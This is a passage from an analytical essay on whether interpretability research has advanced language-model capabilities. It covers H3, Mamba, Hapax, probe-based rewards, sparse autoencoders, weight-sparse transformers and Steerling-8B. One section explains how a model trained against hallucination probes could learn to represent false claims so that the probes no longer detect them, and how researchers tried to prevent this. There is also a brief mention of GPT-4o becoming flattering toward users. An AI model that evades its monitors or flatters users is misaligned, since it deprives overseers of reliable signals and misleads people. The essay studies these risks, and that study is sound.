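Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) extended this approach in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They described their test tasks as grounded in mechanistic interpretability, and made them harder by using longer sequences and more distinct tokens. They used the tasks to identify three properties of attention to imitate: its effect depends on the content of the text, its number of parameters does not grow with text length, and it can connect any two positions. Their Hyena layer alternates gates like those in H3 with long convolutions, which are filters that can span the whole text.

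At 355 million parameters, Hyena came within 0.1 of a transformer's perplexity with about 18% less computation, which Poli and colleagues round to 20%. At the smallest size they tested, it saved almost nothing. It became faster than an optimised version of attention somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and was a hundred times faster at 64,000. For the question of credit, the speed matters less than their side finding that designs ranked in the same order on the toy tasks as on real text. If this holds generally, an engineer can test a new idea on a toy task in minutes and find out that it fails without training a full language model.

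Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, started from the same weakness. They used the induction-heads task alongside selective copying, in which a model has to reproduce a few marked tokens scattered at irregular intervals among filler. Earlier state-space models update the state by the same rule for every token, so they can't decide to keep one token and skip another. Mamba lets the rule depend on the token. For one component of the state, with the simplest choice of constants (A = −1 and B = 1), the update is

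stateₜ = e^(−Δ) × stateₜ₋₁ + (1 − e^(−Δ)) × tokenₜ

In earlier models Δ is a fixed number, while Mamba computes it from the current token. With Δ = 0.01, the state keeps 99% of its old content, and the token has little effect. With Δ = 5, the state keeps less than 1%, and the token replaces almost everything else. The model learns during training which tokens should get a large Δ.

This change rules out the fast convolutions that earlier designs relied on, so Gu and Dao also wrote a new algorithm suited to graphics processors. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size on language, and Mamba generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size. Mamba also solved the induction-heads task on sequences of more than a million tokens, but this result is weaker than it sounds because the task requires the model to remember only one token. A model with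 a fixed-size state must eventually fail the original test of Olsson and colleagues, which repeats a whole random sequence, because a long enough sequence contains more information than the state can hold. A transformer avoids this limit by keeping the whole text available.

Since then, developers have mostly combined the two approaches. AI21's Jamba in 2024, and IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron-H in 2025, all mix Mamba-type layers with a smaller number of attention layers. Work that began with H3 has therefore reached commercial language models, but alongside attention rather than as a replacement for it. Companies with closed models disclose little about their designs, so outsiders can't tell whether the strongest LLMs of 2026 contain Mamba-type layers.

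The transformer remains the baseline for new designs. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a separate copying head to a language model and compares it with ordinary transformers of 1.7 billion parameters. The new models copied random sequences better. At a sequence length of 128, they contained 4 induction heads where ordinary ones had 13 to 15, apparently because the added head had taken over the work of the others. Designers can use the test from 2022 in this way to see how a new design affects the rest of the network, even if the idea for the design came from elsewhere.

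### The dispute over credit

Magdalena Wache brought H3 to the attention of AI safety researchers as a case study. People had worried for some time that interpretability could speed up AI progress, but the worry had been mostly theoretical, and she thought H3 was a real example. Fu and colleagues named the induction-heads paper as an inspiration for H3. Their method processes long texts with much less computation than attention, because its computation grows as n log n with text length n, while attention's grows as n².

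Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, replied that H3 should change few minds. Researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, he said, but as far as he knew none of those advances had contributed to the best models or survived scaling up. He thought Sutton's bitter lesson applied to almost all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks. But the exceptions raised in the discussion were attention, skip connections (which let information bypass a layer), layer normalisation and better encodings of word position, and every modern transformer depends on ideas from this list. Chan himself pointed out that because so few advances last, we learn little from each failure, and a single lasting advance could have a very large effect.

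After reading the Mamba paper, he revised part of this view. He called the line from H3 to Mamba the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete capability externalities. He and Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, had argued that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models, and he now found that argument substantially weaker. But he still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit. Researchers had studied networks on toy tasks long before 2022, and Gu and Dao did not use the measurements that Olsson and colleagues had introduced. Another participant could imagine state-space models reaching the same point without any of this work, and added that "inspired by" can't be quantified.

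So Chan changed his mind about whether such advances last, but not about who should get the credit. The later hybrids support him on the first point, and the papers themselves give him some support on the second. Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for associative recall. Gu and Dao adapted selective copying from another 2016 paper, and they connect the role of Δ to the gates of older recurrent networks. All of these ideas were available before anyone had described an induction head. Interpretability added a reason to think that associative recall and selective copying mattered for language.

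Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, claimed more broadly that transparency research had advanced safety with almost no capability externalities, and he wanted researchers to measure such externalities instead of relying on intuition. He asked for one substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency research had decisively influenced. Someone offered Hyena, adding that interpretability must eventually help people build more reliable systems if it is to be of any use. Hyena is a weak answer. It matched small transformers with less compute, but it didn't set the standard for language models in general, and it is a stretch to say that a set of test tasks had a decisive influence on it. Mamba's descendants have a stronger claim to lasting importance, but the same doubt about decisive influence applies to them.

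### Finding and fixing faults

Understanding an existing network can also help engineers repair it. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic, Potts (2025) argues that critics overlook most of interpretability's successes. He cites H3 and the related design BASED, but puts more weight on years of close study of attention. Two of his examples, attention sinks and outlier values, concern faults that matter when companies run LLMs cheaply.

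The weights an attention head gives to the available positions must add up to 1, even when none of them is relevant. Many heads deal with this by putting most of their weight on the first few tokens, called attention sinks, whatever those tokens are. If a chatbot saves memory in a long conversation by discarding the oldest tokens, it discards the sinks too. The heads then spread their weight over tokens they would otherwise have ignored, and the text becomes incoherent. Engineers who know the cause can prevent this by keeping the first few tokens and discarding later ones instead.

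Outlier values cause large rounding errors when engineers store a model's numbers with less precision to make it smaller and faster. For example, a layer might have one value of 60 while nearly all the others lie between −1 and 1. If 8 bits cover the range from −60 to 60, the levels are about 0.47 apart, so the ordinary values are rounded to only five levels. An engineer who has found the outlier can store it separately and use finer steps for everything else.

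Potts gives no measured gains for these examples. He acknowledges that much of this work was free-form analysis rather than the structured kind interpretability researchers usually publish, but he still counts it as interpretability. His definition covers nearly every engineer who looks inside a network to see what went wrong, which almost guarantees the conclusion that interpretability has contributed to most major advances. He also includes the better encodings of word position that helped make today's long context windows possible. A definition limited to work on features and circuits would exclude most of his examples.

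His oldest example meets Hendrycks's challenge under either definition, though it involves images rather than language. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for showing what the parts of an image classifier respond to. They used it to find a better classifier, which set a new record on ImageNet, the field's main benchmark.

Potts is less positive about interpretability's contribution to safety. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without using any analysis of its internals. Potts had no success story from safety to match those from engineering, which is awkward for a field justified mostly by its value for safety.

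*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) provides a more controlled case. It tests whether a model must learn to copy, as induction heads do, before it can learn other things from its context. Its training method, Hapax, excludes from the training loss every token that an induction head could predict. The model still reads these tokens but is not trained to predict them.

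A token doesn't count if the pair it forms with the token before it has already appeared in the text. In "the cat sat on the mat while the cat slept", the second "cat" doesn't count because "the cat" has already appeared. The second and third "the" both count because "on the" and "while the" are new.

Şahin and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens. They trained one normally, and for the other, the Hapax model, the rule removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. After training, the Hapax model's accuracy at copying random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads scored above 80% on a standard measure of induction-head behaviour, compared with only one in the Hapax model.

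To check that the choice of tokens mattered and not just their number, they trained a third model that ignored the same share of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, it copied correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the Hapax model.

They then gave the two main models 34 tasks that can't be solved by copying the right answer from an example, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt". The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the Hapax model 19.5%. In some tasks, though, the right answer to one question can appear in an example for another, and a model can guess it from there. When Şahin and colleagues removed such cases, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the Hapax model rose to 22.1%. The Hapax model did better on 26 of the 28 tasks with a statistically significant difference.

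This exposes a fault in the ordinary model, which partly relies on answers that already appear in its prompt. But Hapax doesn't produce a better language model overall. After 5,000 steps, its loss on ordinary text was 3.76 (a perplexity of about 43), against 2.67 (about 14) for the ordinary model. Real text repeats itself constantly, so a model that has learned not to copy predicts it less well. The main results come from one run per method, although a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

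The experiment also weakens the hypothesis that led Fu and colleagues to their toy tasks. If a model can learn to complete capital cities with hardly any working induction heads, those heads are unlikely to be the source of most in-context learning. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. They found a second type of head, which copies whole words or concepts, and argued that it may matter more widely. When they disabled the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

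However, the hypothesis didn't have to be true for H3 and Mamba to work. In the training data for Hapax, almost a third of all tokens completed a pair that had already occurred, and a design that can't copy will do badly on those tokens. Even if the 2022 paper was wrong about the wider importance of induction heads, it may still have directed engineers to a task worth solving.

### Internal features as a training signal

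Developers can also use what they read inside a model to train it. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Goodfire, used this method to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Training by reward works well when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. But checking the claims in a long biography takes web searches, and training needs a very large number of these checks.

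A model's internal activity often indicates that a claim is doubtful, even when the model states it confidently. Prasad and colleagues detected this with probes, small classifiers that take that activity as input. They used Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. They trained the probes on claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, had labeled true or false.

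In the finished system, one probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. If a claim looks false, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, score the result, and this score is the main part of the reward. For example, if Gemma gave the wrong birthplace for a composer, a good retraction would identify the birthplace as uncertain, and a good correction would give the right town.

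The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of every 100 false claims the original model would have made, 10 disappeared because the trained model made fewer errors. Another 35 disappeared because the model wrote more carefully after the system inserted corrections into its answer partway through. The model fixed or retracted 13 more. The 58% figure therefore applies to a model with probes attached and 32 attempts at each correction. A company that took only the trained model would get the 10% reduction.

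The trained model scored about the same as before on standard benchmarks, slightly higher on some and slightly lower on others. It made as many factual claims per answer as the original, so it hadn't simply become evasive. The evaluation used the same Gemini grader as the training labels, so any systematic mistakes in its grading could affect both, although Prasad and colleagues also checked samples by hand.

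The largest gain was in cost. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while using Gemini with web search for the same work would have cost an estimated $344,000. Probes that read Gemma's internals also gave better results than Gemma's own written ratings. When each method chose the best of 256 attempted corrections, the probes succeeded almost 15 percentage points more often.

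Many safety researchers dislike this use of interpretability because the same probes can also monitor deployed models. If developers reward a model for satisfying a probe, it may learn to do so without becoming more truthful. For example, it could learn to represent false claims internally in a way the probe no longer detects. The probe would then fail as a monitor, and the developers might not know.

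Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which is given the new model's text as input. The model in training can therefore raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own internals. Another part of the reward requires its text to be legible and relevant. The probes that detect hallucinations also played no part in the reward. After training, the reward probes worked as well on the new model as on the frozen copy.

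This is good evidence, but it covers only one behaviour, one model and 360 training steps. Prasad and colleagues say that the model might still learn to evade the probes with more optimisation. Using a frozen copy doesn't stop the model from finding phrases that the copy wrongly treats as true, and stronger training would push the model harder to find them.

Even without evasion, training on a signal can make it less useful for monitoring. Suppose a probe catches 60 of every 100 false claims, and training on that probe removes 30 of those 60. The probe then catches 30 of the remaining 70, or 43%. The model is more truthful and the probe works as it did before, but it now misses most of the remaining errors. Developers who want to use a probe for both training and monitoring need a second, independent way to find errors.

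### How much of each gain interpretability caused

Chan expressed his doubts about Mamba using the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing up a joint result. It adds the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with its average contribution. Fu and colleagues report enough perplexities for a rough calculation. Perplexity falls by 4.4, from 24.0 with Gated State Spaces alone to 19.6 with H3 and two attention layers. The H3 layer contributes 3.0 of this if added first but only 0.2 if added after the attention layers, an average of 1.6. The attention layers contribute 4.2 if added first and 1.4 if added second, an average of 2.8. The H3 layer therefore accounts for about 36% of the improvement.

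Only part of that 36% is due to interpretability, since the layer also drew on older work on recurrent networks and on more efficient forms of attention. The results don't show how large that part is. The 0.2 may be more relevant than the average for the hybrids that developers went on to build, because those models also have attention layers. All of these measurements come from small models, and nobody has published the same comparison at the scale of a modern LLM.

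To judge acceleration, it may be more useful to estimate how much later the advance would have come without the interpretability work. Several groups were already trying to make state-space models work for language, and the relevant toy tasks had existed for years. One of these groups would likely have noticed the problem with recall before long. In that case, the induction-heads paper brought H3 and Mamba forward by months, or perhaps a year, rather than making them possible. This is a guess, and a group that reached a similar design without having read the paper would be better evidence.

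The cause is much clearer in Hapax. Şahin and colleagues took their rule for leaving out tokens directly from the description of the circuit, and comparison with a model that ignored random tokens shows that the rule made the difference. Interpretability therefore caused nearly all of the change, including the better scores on the stricter tests and the much worse predictions of ordinary text. The repair for attention sinks also follows directly from the diagnosis, but finding the sinks took little more than looking at where the attention went.

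For features as rewards, the answer depends on the alternative. The probes made corrections noticeably more successful than asking Gemma to judge itself did, but compared with paying Gemini to check every claim, they mainly saved money. A developer with a large enough budget could have trained on Gemini's verdicts without looking inside the model. Still, a ninetyfold saving can determine whether anyone does the training at all, and it matters most to developers with little money.

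Published papers are also a biased sample. Academics have reasons to mention a fashionable inspiration even if it played a small part in their work, which makes interpretability's influence look larger than it is. Companies that improve a product after studying its internals have reasons to keep quiet, which makes that influence look smaller. Outsiders can't tell which effect is stronger.

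## What sparse and structured training costs and gains

The most direct way to test premise 2, that the performance gains from readable structure outweigh its drawbacks, is to build the structure into a language model and measure the result. Two companies have done this, with very different outcomes. OpenAI forced nearly all of a model's connections to zero, and the model needed at least a hundred times as much compute to reach the same level of capability. Guide Labs added a layer of named concepts to a larger model and reports a very small penalty. Neither experiment resembles the sparse methods that companies use to make their models cheaper.

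### Three things called sparsity

A sparse *explanation* of a model uses few active features, and a sparse *model* has few non-zero weights. Researchers pursue both mainly to make models easier to understand.

A model's *computation* is sparse when it skips part of the work to save time or memory. For example, a mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Most of its weights are still non-zero, so it is no easier to interpret than any other network.

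Sparse attention also reduces computation, because each token attends to selected blocks of the earlier text instead of all of it. *SparDA* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adds a small component that predicts which blocks the next layer will need, so that the computer can fetch them from slower memory in advance. On two models with 8 billion parameters, this made text generation up to 1.7 times as fast as ordinary sparse attention with the same kind of storage, at about the same accuracy. It did not make the models easier to interpret, so speed-ups of this kind are not evidence for premise 2, even when they come from methods called sparse.

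### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder takes an existing model's internal activity at one token, a list of numbers h, and tries to rebuild it from a set of feature directions W, each used with some strength z. Training minimises

loss = ‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the real and rebuilt activity. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute strengths of all the features multiplied by a constant λ.

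Suppose there are only two features, "French" and "cooking", that their directions are at right angles, and that λ is 1. At some word, the activity has strength 3 in the "French" direction and 0.4 in the "cooking" direction.

| Strength given to "French" | Strength given to "cooking" | Reconstruction error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.16 | 3 | 3.16 |
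| 2.5 | 0 | 0.41 | 2.5 | 2.91 |

The last row is the best possible answer. In this simple case, the penalty lowers each strength by λ/2, or to zero if it is weaker than that. The explanation becomes "this word is about something French", which is easy to read but leaves out the cooking. Real autoencoders have thousands of features, and training adjusts their directions as well as their strengths.

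None of this changes the language model's weights. If engineers replace the model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model loses the trace of cooking and some of the French, and usually predicts slightly worse. Developers can use what they read to train or steer the model, as Goodfire did when it used probes as a source of reward, but any improvement then comes from the added training or steering.

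### Whether the features capture reasoning

The same arithmetic suggests that an autoencoder will tend to miss content spread weakly over many directions. Passages of step-by-step reasoning differ widely in content, but many contain the same few words, such as "wait" or "let". Suppose a passage has strength 3 in the direction for "wait", and the rest of its reasoning is spread over 100 other directions with strength 0.3 in each. The two parts have the same total squared strength, since 3² = 9 and 100 × 0.3² = 9. With λ at 1, however, the penalty removes everything below 0.5, so the autoencoder keeps only the direction for "wait".

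*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proved a general version of this for an idealised autoencoder, then tested real ones in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Each test used the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. Earlier studies had used this kind of comparison to identify "reasoning features".

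The first test inserted a few of the words most strongly associated with each feature into ordinary text. If a feature detects reasoning, adding "wait" to a recipe shouldn't activate it. Yet between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination became measurably more active. That range includes some weak effects, but in the main experiments between 23% and 66% of features showed a large effect.

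The next test used Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, to search for counterexamples to the features that had passed. For each feature, over up to ten rounds, the model generated a hypothesis about what activated it, text without reasoning that should activate it, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. None of the 248 features tested this way met the standard for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

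The standard was strict, and an adversary with ten attempts could probably fool a detector of almost anything. The result also applies only to single features, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a model could spread its reasoning over many features, none of which would pass the test alone. But the study undermines the practice of labelling a feature "reasoning" because it is more active on reasoning text.

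Ma and colleagues also provide limited evidence on whether amplifying such features improves capability. They amplified each of the top three candidate reasoning features in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and none improved its accuracy on either of two hard benchmarks. Accuracy on competition mathematics was 26.7% without amplification and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with it. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%.

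Julius Adebayo, the head of Guide Labs, makes a broader criticism in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024). He cites work in which autoencoders with partly random components scored as well as fully trained ones on standard interpretability tests, and he points out that retraining an autoencoder from a different random start produces different features. His company sells an alternative, but the underlying problem is hard to dispute. If nobody trained the model to keep its concepts separate, an autoencoder may find a separation that the model doesn't use.

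### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, apply the constraint to the model's own connections. Neurons in an ordinary transformer have thousands of connections, and training tends to spread each concept over many neurons. If each neuron can have only a few connections, spreading a concept out uses connections that the network needs elsewhere.

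The researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix by magnitude, up to a set limit, and changed the rest to zero. If a matrix contains the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and 0.02 and the limit is two, it becomes 0.9, 0, 0.4 and 0. The next step still calculates an update for every weight, so a zeroed weight can come back if its update is large enough. The network starts dense, and the limit usually tightens over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is left.

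To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. A pruning program gives every neuron and channel an on-off switch and looks for the smallest set of parts that can still do the task. Parts that are switched off output their average value over ordinary code rather than zero. This method, called mean ablation, gives the rest of the network a normal-looking signal that carries no information about the task. The program removes parts until the circuit only just reaches a target loss, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86%.

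In the reverse test, switching off only the circuit made performance much worse. The circuits were therefore enough to do the tasks, and the full network needed them.

The clearest example is the circuit that closes quotation marks. In Python, a string that opens with a single quote must close with a single quote, and one that opens with a double quote must close with a double. The circuit works in two steps:

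1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quote. A second neuron is positive at a double quote and negative at a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head at the end of the string uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote, and copies the second neuron's value from there. A positive value makes the model close with a double quote, and a negative value with a single.

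The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could list everything they affect.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages the open brackets over the text so far instead of counting them, so two open brackets give 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long nested list would make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is a small example of premise 1b, because studying a readable model revealed a fault in unreadable ones.

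Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. They chose these circuits because they looked simple, so these are the best cases. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

### What the zeros cost

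A sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code about equally well, as measured by pretraining loss. But the sparse model needed far more computing power to reach that loss.

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved the predictions and also shrank the circuits. One reason is that a network can arrange 1,000 non-zero weights in far more ways among a million positions than among 10,000.

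Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Training longer on more data improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Most of their weights are zero, but this saves little time if the non-zero weights are scattered at random, because graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. With scattered weights, the processor must either multiply all the zeros too or use its slower parts. The training code mostly multiplied the zeros, so a very wide sparse network needed about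 as much computation as a dense one of the same width, but predicted only as well as a much smaller dense one.

Gao and colleagues suggest several software improvements that would reduce the penalty, but they don't expect it to disappear, because even a chip designed for scattered weights would need extra wiring to send each one to the right place. A network with few non-zero weights takes fewer bits to write down, but the description-length argument links compression to prediction, not to the compute needed to train or run the network.

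The paper concludes that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability. In announcing it on the AI Alignment Forum, Leo Gao (leogao, 2025) gave a more modest goal of building one fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He hopes this would help researchers develop a general theory of how such systems think. In a reply, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve many more parts than two neurons and an attention head. Gao and colleagues raise a similar worry in the paper, that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

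### Bridges to ordinary models

A sparse model might help explain a dense one even if it can't compete with it. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model and connected them with *bridges*. At each layer, a bridge translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's and back. The training objective is for a computation to start in one model, finish in the other, and give nearly the same prediction as the dense model alone.

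They then used the sparse model to edit the dense one. When a string opened with a double quote, they changed the sparse model's quote-type signal to the value for a single quote and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon had a weaker effect. Both experiments used four-layer models, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

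Bridges matter for the dual-use argument because they would bring the benefits of weight sparsity to the models that companies use. However, they mostly transfer an explanation, which does not itself improve the dense model's predictions. An engineer could still use the explanation to find and fix a fault, as with the brackets, but that improvement would come through the design route.

The main technical dispute in 2026 is whether the circuits are faithful, meaning whether they show what the full network does. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the claim of readability to single weights, but also cites a critique titled *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged part of the problem. They tested their circuits with mean ablation, which replaces the value of each supposedly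 irrelevant part with its average. In early trials, the circuits did much worse on a stricter test that instead uses the value the part had on some other text, which restores the variation that averaging removes.

Scale has changed less. In a 2026 review of the field, Barez and colleagues still report that readability becomes hard to preserve at tens of millions of non-zero parameters and that the training is much more expensive than usual. Researchers mainly use the models as research tools, and *Sparse Transformer* (2026) calls them a controlled testbed for interpretability.

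### Steerling-8B

Adebayo of Guide Labs, by contrast, writes that the company's model, Steerling-8B, demonstrates that "capability and understanding are not at odds". Guide Labs released it in February 2026, and *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls the model the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

Most LLMs write one token at a time. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens and can work on several at once. Its readable part sits between the main network and the output. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes about 33,000 concepts that people can recognise, learned from labelled text, and about 100,000 more that the model discovered during training. A remainder carries whatever the concepts miss. The score of each possible next word is then a simple sum:

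score = named concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

If the word "enzyme" has a score of 5.0, for instance, 2.6 might come from named concepts such as genetics, 1.8 from discovered concepts, which nobody named in advance, and 0.6 from the remainder. The named and discovered concepts together would then account for 88% of the score, close to the average that the company reports.

To train this model, Guide Labs had to label more than a trillion tokens with concepts, which it did with an automatic system, according to its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026).

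All the published figures for Steerling's capability come from the company. At release, Guide Labs said that it beat LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B, two models from 2023, on the average of seven benchmarks while using less computation. The technical report puts it within about 10% of the average score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. It also gives scores before and after a second, shorter stage of training:

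| Benchmark | What it tests | After main training | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 29.8% | about 47% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 14.0% | 44.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 48.4% | 52.3% |
| HellaSwag | Everyday common sense | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 59.6% | 64.2% |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 4.9% | 8.5% |
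| MBPP | Writing simple programs | 0.4% | 11.0% |

After training on 1.2 trillion tokens, the model scored barely above chance (25%) on MMLU. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a schedule that hid too many tokens late in training and to data that contained little mathematics or code. Neither mistake has much to do with readability. We therefore can't use Steerling's scores to determine how much the concept layer lowers performance, since they also reflect these mistakes, a smaller budget and an unusual type of model.

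A better comparison comes from the smaller models that Madsen and colleagues trained with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. They tested both diffusion models and ordinary models that generate one token at a time. They report that the layer shifts the scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount, and conclude that the penalty doesn't grow with scale.

The second claim doesn't quite follow from the first, because even a small difference in the scaling exponent would make the loss penalty grow slowly with scale. The exponent determines how fast the loss falls as computation C increases. Suppose, for example, that the loss falls as C^(−0.050) without concepts and as C^(−0.049) with them. Each thousandfold increase in computation would then make the loss with concepts another 0.7% worse relative to the loss without them. A difference that small may not matter,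 and the layer's share of the parameters does shrink quickly, from about 89% in a model with 10 million parameters to 4% in Steerling.

After the main training, adding a concept to Steerling's activity didn't reliably make it write about that concept, and about a third of the less common concepts never had any effect. In one full-size experiment with a proper control, Madsen and colleagues repeated a short training run with and without extra practice at responding to concepts. The practice improved the quality of the steered text and left average accuracy across five benchmarks essentially unchanged, at 51.9% with the practice and 52.0% without it.

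### How much of Steerling is readable

The performance loss is small partly because the structure covers so little of the network. The concepts enter only at the last step before the output, after a transformer with billions of dense weights has computed which ones apply. A reader can see that "genetics" contributed to the word "enzyme" but not how the network identified the passage as being about genetics. The quote-closing circuit does expose that kind of computation, though only for a very simple task.

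A forum post about *Steerling-8B* raises a different objection. Because training rewards the model for matching its concepts to human labels, it could learn to look interpretable while the concepts had no real effect on its decisions. The design partly answers this, because the output is a sum over the concepts and changing one must change the scores. Performance on several benchmarks also fell only slightly when Guide Labs removed the remainder.

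An outside test is consistent with this. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares several interpretable models by switching groups of concepts on and off and measuring the probability of related words. The contrast was sharpest in Steerling, where suppressing a group of concepts brought the probability of its words close to zero. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the paper intervenes in Steerling's early layers but changes only the concept values in the other models. The test also measures control rather than capability. Nobody outside the company appears to have published a comparison of Steerling's benchmark scores, or a matched model of the same size without concepts.

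Control doesn't show that a concept's label is accurate. Madsen and colleagues asked a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each concept's most strongly linked words fitted its label. The average was 3.77 after the second stage of training, so the labels are mostly reasonable but would sometimes mislead a regulator who relied on them.

### Where structure has paid

In June 2026, announcing the technical report, Guide Labs wrote that capability and interpretability "can improve together". This means that larger models with more training improved on both measures, much as larger weight-sparse models did. It does not establish premise 2, because two measures can rise together without either causing the other. Premise 2 requires the readable model to outperform an unreadable one built with the same resources, and neither company has reported that.

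In these cases, the penalty grows as the structure constrains more of the model's computation. A sparse autoencoder constrains none of it and leaves the model's capability unchanged. Steerling's concept layer constrains the last step, with what seems to be a small penalty. Weight sparsity constrains every step and multiplies the compute needed by at least a hundred. Three cases don't establish a general rule, but they suggest that making an LLM fully readable would not also make it stronger.

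The measured gains are mostly in control. Adebayo reports that suppressing the concepts responsible for harmful text cut Steerling's harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples achieved. This is again the company's own figure. In the small simulated worlds of the earlier experiments, recovering the true variables reduced the computation needed for planning, and DSReg's sparse structure improved control without harming prediction. These last two results are the best evidence for premise 2, but they come from robot arms and images rather than text.

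Useful sparse structure can also appear without anyone imposing it. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that less than 1% of the units in some layers of ordinary LLMs were enough to predict whether the model would answer correctly. In one model, switching off the top 1% of units in a single layer cut accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over the four layers they tried, while switching off the same number at random barely affected it. They also used related units, which track whether each step of an answer is going well, to guide the model's search for solutions. They describe the evidence that these units cause good reasoning as preliminary. If it holds up, a developer could use such structure without sparse training, but the gain would come from studying a finished network and would count towards premise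 1b.

Premise 2 therefore has no direct support for LLMs so far. The argument that a readable model also predicts or plans better is based on much smaller systems, and it matters for LLMs only if those gains carry over to them.

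## Whether world-model gains carry over to large language models

Premise 3, that gains from readable world models carry over to LLMs, assumes that LLMs do not already model the world accurately. If they did, a better method would add little. The best-known evidence for this assumption comes from networks trained on taxi routes in Manhattan.

### Good directions without a good map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network that gives good directions has learned the map. They turned the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides into lists of turns, each with an origin, a destination and directions such as "north, north, east". They then trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next turn. The transformers saw only these lists, not the underlying map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846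 streets. Some models trained on shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some on random walks.

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new origin-destination pairs. Nearly every turn it predicted was legal, but this is a weak test. In a game where two players drop discs into a grid with 7 columns and 1,000 rows until it is full, a program that picks columns at random, regardless of which are full, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

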